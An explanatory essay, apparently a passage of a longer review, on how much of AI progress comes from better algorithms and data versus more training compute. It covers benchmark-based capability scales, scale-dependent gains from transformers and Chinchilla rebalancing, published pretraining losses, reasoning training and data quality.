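Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but it probably doesn't justify the full ninefold correction. At 13% a year, the compute needed to match GPT-2 would have fallen by a factor of about 2.4 in seven years, not 700. Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about the same compute to train and scores much better on MMLU. This implies a gain of twofold to fivefold a year. These are only two comparisons, and better data could explain part of the second, but both are hard to reconcile with a yearly gain of 13%.

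### Putting all models on one scale

Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to what current models can do, and most benchmarks are too easy or too hard to compare models many years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each score follows the formula

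score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

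To separate algorithms from compute, the team assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the value of additional compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. This helps with Whitfill's problem, because differences in algorithms can't distort the slope if the algorithms don't differ. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute bought about 0.39 units. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

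Better algorithms and data alone would thus have delivered about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year, or slightly more than half. The share calculated from the 2024 study's figures is smaller, at roughly 42%.

The sixfold figure is weakly supported, however. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The yearly gain was fivefold and fourfold for the first two, and twentyfold for LLaMA 3.1. The researchers distrust this last result but found no good reason to drop it. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from no gain to 50-fold. Other ways of analysing the data gave central estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold. The researchers also had too little data to test whether a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so they assumed that it does.

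Comparing individual models can give badly wrong estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth as much compute to train. Someone who treated this as a monthly trend would conclude that efficiency improves 244 million-fold a year.

Developers may also train their models to do well on famous benchmarks. Ho and Denain's team tested this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they ignore. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a small difference that could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the ignored benchmarks can still resemble the ones companies train for.

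### The newest estimates

Some later estimates are much higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which a commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold per year, with a range of 2 to 200.

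Scher measured how fast others catch up, which is useful for predicting how soon a capability will spread. It is less useful for estimating how much of the progress at the frontier came from better algorithms and how much from computing power, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and already knows that the goal is possible, while the leader had neither advantage.

In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that the yearly efficiency gain, including post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The article also points out that at a tenfold yearly gain, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs do not look different enough for that. Better data may explain much of the gap, in which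 case the tenfold estimate doesn't mainly measure progress in algorithms.

Estimates closer to threefold come from separate evidence, the prices companies charge for using models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. It used only open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the figure at 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and notes that this is close to the rate for pretraining. The agreement is encouraging, but prices reflect the cost of running a model, which developers can lower by spending more on training.

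Gundlach gives a lower estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, putting algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They report that limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but that the limit in mathematics kept rising. Progress at fixed compute may therefore be fast in some subjects and slow in others, so an average over benchmarks depends on which subjects it includes.

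### What the different rates imply

Suppose a developer reaches some result this year with 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in two years the same result will require 10²⁵/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it improves sixfold a year, the result will require 10²⁵/6², or about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The rates differ by a factor of two, but the compute required differs by a factor of four after two years and 32 after five.

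The rate also determines how much of the growth in effective compute came from algorithms and data rather than from more training compute. The last column of this table gives that share for each estimate, counted in orders of magnitude. It assumes that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, the figure given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Cost of the 10²⁵ FLOP result after two years | Share from algorithms and data |
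|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's first-pass correction | 1.13× | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded | 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2.8 × 10²³ | 53% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ | 59% |

Excluding Whitfill's correction, which looks too severe, central estimates of the share of progress due to algorithms and data range from two-fifths to three-fifths. These estimates differ less than the dispute over the yearly gain might suggest. Computing power and improvements in algorithms and data have both mattered a great deal, and the evidence is too weak to say which has mattered more.

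### Why a share of the credit isn't a forecast

These shares come from a period when compute and algorithms were improving together, so they don't show how much progress either would have produced alone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objected to using such figures to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the search for better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute.

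More data of the same kind would help researchers estimate the size of the residual. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they used to train their models, because outside estimates have been uncertain since 2024. But more data would not settle this question, because the models would still come from laboratories that chose their algorithms and compute together. Whitfill therefore recommends experiments in which researchers vary one and hold the other fixed.

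## Do better algorithms pay off mainly on large computers?

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (last revised in November 2026) to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. When they retrained small models with old and new methods, they could account for very little of the gain. They could account for most of it, measured in orders of magnitude, only because some methods seem to help more as training compute grows.

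### Replacing one component at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system, or swap in an older version, and see how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. After each swap, they retuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose this target because every altered model could reach it. The target is very easy, since a model with that loss typically gives the right token a probability of only 0.5%.

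| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | After each step | Before each step | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, which turns errors into adjustments | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple non-linear operation in each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
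| Schedule for shrinking the learning rate | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |

Analysts usually assume that such gains multiply. If they did, reversing everything in the table except the optimiser would have raised the compute needed 3.55-fold, but it raised it only 1.33-fold. For all the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

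The exact shortfall is uncertain. These figures come from curves fitted to many runs, and when the researchers compared individual runs instead, they got 2.7 rather than 1.33 and 5.9 rather than 7.9. With both methods, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, so multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will probably overstate progress.

### Training old and new designs at several sizes

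An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and an older style of transformer at a range of sizes. The transformers had from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They trained every model on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

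The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a stricter target of 4.4. The transformer's advantage more than tripled between the two targets, with no change to either design.

Most other improvements didn't behave this way. As they grew, the modern and older-style transformers improved at nearly the same rate, and so did transformers trained with each of the two optimisers. The later refinements therefore seem to help by a small factor that is roughly constant across model sizes.

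*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already drawn a similar distinction. The improvements that the researchers classed as dependent on compute were all changes to the attention mechanism. In tests on a small model, these did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the other improvements helped at every size tested. A laboratory that tried the compute-dependent changes only on small models would have had good reason to discard them.

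### Why the gain grows

The growth follows from the shape of scaling laws. Suppose that training with compute C gives a reducible loss of a·C^−α under the old method and b·C^−β under the new one. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new method needs compute C′ such that

b·C′^−β = a·C^−α

Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

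If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing as long as both curves hold.

Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these values, ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of a transformer's. The difference looks small, but it compounds with every further tenfold increase. The formula becomes roughly 0.00024 × C^0.28, which gives:

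| LSTM's training compute | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340× |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. Only the top row is within the range of the experiments, the largest of which used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The gain also depends on which model has the stated budget. The table fixes the LSTM's compute, which gives a gain of 340 at 10²² FLOP. If the transformer has 10²² FLOP instead, it would, on the same curves, match an LSTM trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a gain of more than 3,000, almost ten times as large.

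This result partly supports both sides of the debate. The transformer would have been a useful but modest improvement without more compute, but it also considerably increased the benefit of each new data centre.

### A better division of the same compute

A gain can also depend on scale when the network itself stays the same. One example is the change from Kaplan's 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla advice. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula for loss was correct, worked out the loss a developer would get by following the 2020 advice, and then found the least compute that would give the same loss if divided optimally.

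With 10²⁴ FLOP, the 2020 advice gives a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 140 billion tokens. According to the formula, the best division is about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The gain from using the formula's division instead is a factor of roughly 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, falls to almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, then rises to 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The two recipes agree near the scale at which Kaplan's team worked, so nobody working at that scale could have seen that the advice was poor.

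The larger figures are probably too high because the calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants. With the corrected constants, the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is about 8 rather than 18. The gain still grows with compute, but more slowly.

### Extending the curves to 2023

At the compute scale of a notable 2023 model, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they considered. The last factor includes a twofold gain from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters on each token. They took the twofold figure from other papers. The three factors multiply to about 3,360.

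The two gains that grow with compute make up 88% of this total, measured in orders of magnitude. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions could explain the rest.

A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, which isn't far below the usual threefold estimate but has a different cause. Ho's team used the calendar date as a stand-in for better algorithms. If most of the gain comes from using a 2017 architecture on ever larger computers, then the date partly reflected growth in compute as well.

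Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold for models kept at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute fixed at that level, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

### Progress compared with what?

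If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design repeatedly, using more compute each time. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases. The gain over ordinary dense transformers is always twofold, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

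Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows whether the developer's methods are improving on its previous ones. An analyst who keeps comparing new models with a 2012 design could report rapid algorithmic progress for years after researchers stopped finding useful ideas.

The zero in this example holds only if mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every size, which is doubtful. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted scaling laws to such models and found that their advantage over dense models grows with compute. It predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its parameters on each token. But a theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and not the exponent, which would keep the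 gain roughly flat. If the empirical result holds at larger sizes, the share of progress that depends on scale is higher than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

They may also understate how much the benefit of the newer transformer components grows with computing power. They treat the gap between modern and older-style transformers as constant, but their fitted exponents are 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the older one. If that small difference is real, the newer components would be worth about twice as much at 10²² FLOP as at 10¹⁶.

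Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites research which found that filtering training data helps at small budgets but becomes counterproductive with enough compute. So not every promising result from a small model will look better on a large one.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest experimental runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fitted curves give total gains near the 2023 estimate for a transformer trained with roughly 10²² FLOP, which requires extending the transformer's curve by five orders of magnitude. Finding the matching LSTM requires extending its curve by about eight, to a size at which nobody has trained one. Chinchilla used nearly 60 times as much compute as this hypothetical transformer, so the same curves would give an even larger gain for the largest models of the period.

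Over such a wide range of compute, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, a change of less than 0.007, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they also let the curves depart from the measured losses, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain in every case. The finding that these gains grow with scale is therefore much more certain than the figure of 3,360.

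A badly tuned LSTM could produce a misleading exponent. The researchers started with settings from 2017 and tested some changes. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and using two layers instead of one made the results worse. But they found very little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change how it grows. Similarly, researchers long thought the optimiser SGD was inherently unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found that it does nearly as well with the right settings.

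The experiments may have favoured the LSTM because all the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens. LSTMs fall behind mainly on the later tokens of a passage, so longer passages might well have widened the gap.

The experiments also didn't vary the training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Better data can also change the exponent, so it might be another scale-dependent improvement that these experiments couldn't detect.

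The analysis also doesn't cover methods introduced after 2023, most importantly the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Forethought suspects that this also works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, but calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. The study also measures only pretraining loss, not useful ability.

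Benchmark scores can't yet fill these gaps. In the 2025 study that put many benchmarks on one scale, an algorithmic improvement that helps more when more compute is used would raise k, the value of additional compute, and not just b, the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues compared models from different years that used similar amounts of compute. They found that capability rose by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with no clear pattern as the amount of compute changed.

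### Did developers find what they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the experiments refute the simple model in which capability equals algorithms times compute. To show how far the dependence could go, they offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose training compute (T) is 100 and the quality of the algorithms (A) is 50, so that capability (C) is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing further, because there isn't enough compute to make use of it. But if T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. If capability worked this way, some improvements in algorithms would help only once somebody built a bigger computer.

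They also offer an explanation that makes the historical pattern seem less inevitable. Developers may have found methods that favour large computers because they were scaling up and wanted such methods. Researchers with little compute have no reason to look for an algorithm that helps only in an enormous training run, and they couldn't test one if they found it. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might focus on getting more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If it is possible here, the small gains at small scale reflect where people looked more than what they could have found.

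The transformer doesn't fit this explanation very well. It was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the easiest target, so researchers who wanted only better small models would have had good reason to adopt it. The reply gets more support from the training time needed to match GPT-2, a fixed and modest target. That time fell by an average of about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the first version of the Gundlach paper implies a small-scale rate of 1.5-fold. But training time can also fall because programmers make better use of the chips, and some of the methods may have come from laboratories with far more compute. A fairer test would give capable researchers a small, fixed budget for several years and reward them only for what they achieved within it.

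## Did recent gains come from bigger models, reasoning or data?

Language models have improved quickly since 2023, the last year that Gundlach and colleagues covered, but outsiders could not tell which stage of training produced the gains. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their models. Pretraining loss describes the base model, before any reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the finished model's ability gives a rough idea of how much came from pretraining and how much from later training.

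### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures for log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%, and in 2026 the loss fell below 0.8, or more than 45%. These losses aren't comparable with the 1.97 that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla, because the test text and the tokenizer are different.

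Loss fell very unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, fits two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The first rate averages a large drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long stretch of hardly any change, so the difference between 2025 and 2026 is even larger than the difference between the two rates.

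OpenAI attributes the 2026 drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without saying how much each contributed. It gives automation less credit, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures as evidence that pretraining still works, but would like to see them plotted against training FLOP, which would help show whether OpenAI trained larger models or found a better recipe. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and co-founder Sam McCandlish credits many recent gains to better algorithms and not just to more compute.

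### Could the curve be misleading?

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, the average rises to 1.00 and the model looks worse. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 could be an artefact of the switch. The switch can't explain the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

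Companies could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested doing so. For now, Microsoft can compare its models with OpenAI's directly, because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

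The use of code as test data raises a different doubt. A developer who adds more code to the training mix will probably get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves little at anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the decisions that pretraining teams still work on. OpenAI itself says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data it trained them on. The test set is also small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written several essays on AI scaling, worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

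Even a perfectly measured curve would be hard to convert into compute, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. Suppose reducible loss, the part above that minimum, shrinks with compute at the exponent of 0.154 from the original Chinchilla fit. A fall from 0.904 to 0.76 would then be equivalent to about three times the compute if the minimum were zero, but about 65 times if it were 0.6. For the same reason, it makes sense that OpenAI expects small reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the limit.

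### Nearly equal loss, very different ability

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, give the same figures:

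| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Anthropic measures its models' loss on different data and in different units, so a reader can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

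OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, unlike GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed, but capability rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Among the Claude models, most of the improvement came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first with an extended reasoning mode. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

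GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3. GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, and GPT-4.5 beat it by ten points. Nine months of better post-training may explain some of that difference. The larger pretraining run still seems to have helped, though less than reinforcement learning did in about the same period.

AECI scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's technical reports, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The table also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning on the model's parameters from the effect of letting the finished model work longer on each question.

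### Why pretraining runs stopped growing for a while

In 2024 and 2025 many people took the disappointing results of large training runs as proof that scaling had ended. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) listed several signs of this. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were unhappy with recent large runs. OpenAI's Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and then removed the release date from its website.

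The research firm SemiAnalysis, however, reported that Anthropic had finished the missing Opus, that it performed as well as its size would predict, and that Anthropic used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. A company has little reason to sell a large model if it can transfer most of the model's ability to a small one and sell that at a much lower price. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for the earlier Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with other distilled models, outsiders might credit algorithms for an improvement that depended on a large training run.

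GPT-5 broke the pattern more clearly. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5. According to the publication Transformer, this was because OpenAI didn't have enough chips and had found ways to get more performance from the same compute.

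Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He adds that a hundredfold jump in training compute every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which is unrealistic. A jump every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which is still ambitious but might be feasible.

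On this account, the pause happened because, for a couple of years, an additional chip was more useful for reinforcement learning or answering questions than for pretraining. It isn't evidence that larger models had stopped improving. OpenAI's loss began falling again in 2026, which fits this explanation better than a permanent limit, though only OpenAI knows how much larger its training runs have become.

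### How a model learns to reason

Suppose a developer gives a model a mathematics problem with a known answer and lets it make 16 attempts. Each attempt is a long piece of text that ends in an answer, and a program scores it 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. One common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

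Nobody marks the individual steps, but over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or starting again after a contradiction, become more common. The attempts also tend to get longer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so writing more tokens lets it do more calculation on a hard problem, and it can use its earlier steps as notes.

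The method fails if all 16 attempts fail, because every attempt is then exactly average and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If its success rate is 1%, the chance falls to 15%. At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is less than 0.2%, and the developer would waste almost all of the compute.

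Reasoning therefore depended on earlier progress in pretraining. OpenAI says that GPT-4 could already make productive use of written-out steps, and that this led the company to train the ability deliberately. In 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked". Douglas thought this had been conclusively shown only in competitive programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Developers have since extended the method to long software jobs.

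Progress on broad measures of capability also sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024, but a trend fitted to scattered points can easily misdate a change by a few months.

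A comparison between companies makes the explanation more convincing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that this later acceleration may simply have come from large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI, though many people attribute it to AI agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company got one large boost from adopting a new method, which wouldn't imply that progress will keep accelerating.

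### A better algorithm that needs more chips

Supporters of algorithms can fairly count reasoning as evidence for their side. OpenAI gained 22 points on AECI using base models with almost the same loss. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that, on some benchmarks, reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That would make it one of the larger algorithmic improvements since the transformer.

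But reasoning also gave developers two new ways to use chips. They can run more reinforcement learning, and they can let the finished model work longer. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is the clearest example of the second. According to *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. If all the agents ran the whole time, the same work would have taken a single agent about a hundred years. A company with a few dozen chips could not have done this in four days, even with the same model.

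Pretraining probably also contributed to results like this. OpenAI says that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once it moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but does not necessarily accept that the new base model was the cause, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Giving an older base model the same reinforcement learning and the same number of agents would test this, but nobody has published such a test.

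Ord is sceptical about how far the new methods can go. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models to show that raising test-time compute a hundredfold improved scores about as much as raising reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold. Increases of that size were practical at first because developers had started from very little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half of the budget, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

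Ord concludes that most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning, which customers or developers must pay for every time they use the model. A developer pays only once for an improvement from pretraining, and it helps with every later answer. This is a serious reason to doubt that reinforcement learning will repeat the gains from pretraining between GPT-2 and GPT-4. However, like the scaling curves for pretraining, the charts cover only one training recipe, and an early one.

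### Is most of the progress really better data?

Better training data, rather than larger models or cleverer methods, may explain most of the recent gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of old and new model recipes and datasets. For each year they studied, they took a publicly known recipe and a public collection of text, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText in 2019 to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb in 2025. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb contains text that a trained classifier selected from a far larger scrape of the internet as likely to improve a model.

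Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by loss because the training text differed. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and worked out how much less compute models trained with the newer ingredients needed to match those trained with the older ones. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| What they updated from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
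|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Data | 1.51× | 12× |
| Both | 1.57× | About 15× |

Data therefore brought about three times as large a gain as the model recipe. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed bonus for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the savings in compute overlap a good deal, since the separate savings multiply to 44-fold while the recipe and data together saved only 15-fold. The 2025 recipe would have saved only about another 1.25-fold for someone who already had the 2025 data, while the data would have saved about another fourfold for someone who already had the recipe. Data brought the larger gain in either order, at least for small models on these tests.

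However, the choice of years makes data look more important. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs, which produced by far the largest gain in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. It also leaves out better tokenizers and methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. Patel and Han tuned only the learning rate carefully, and they think the true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars.

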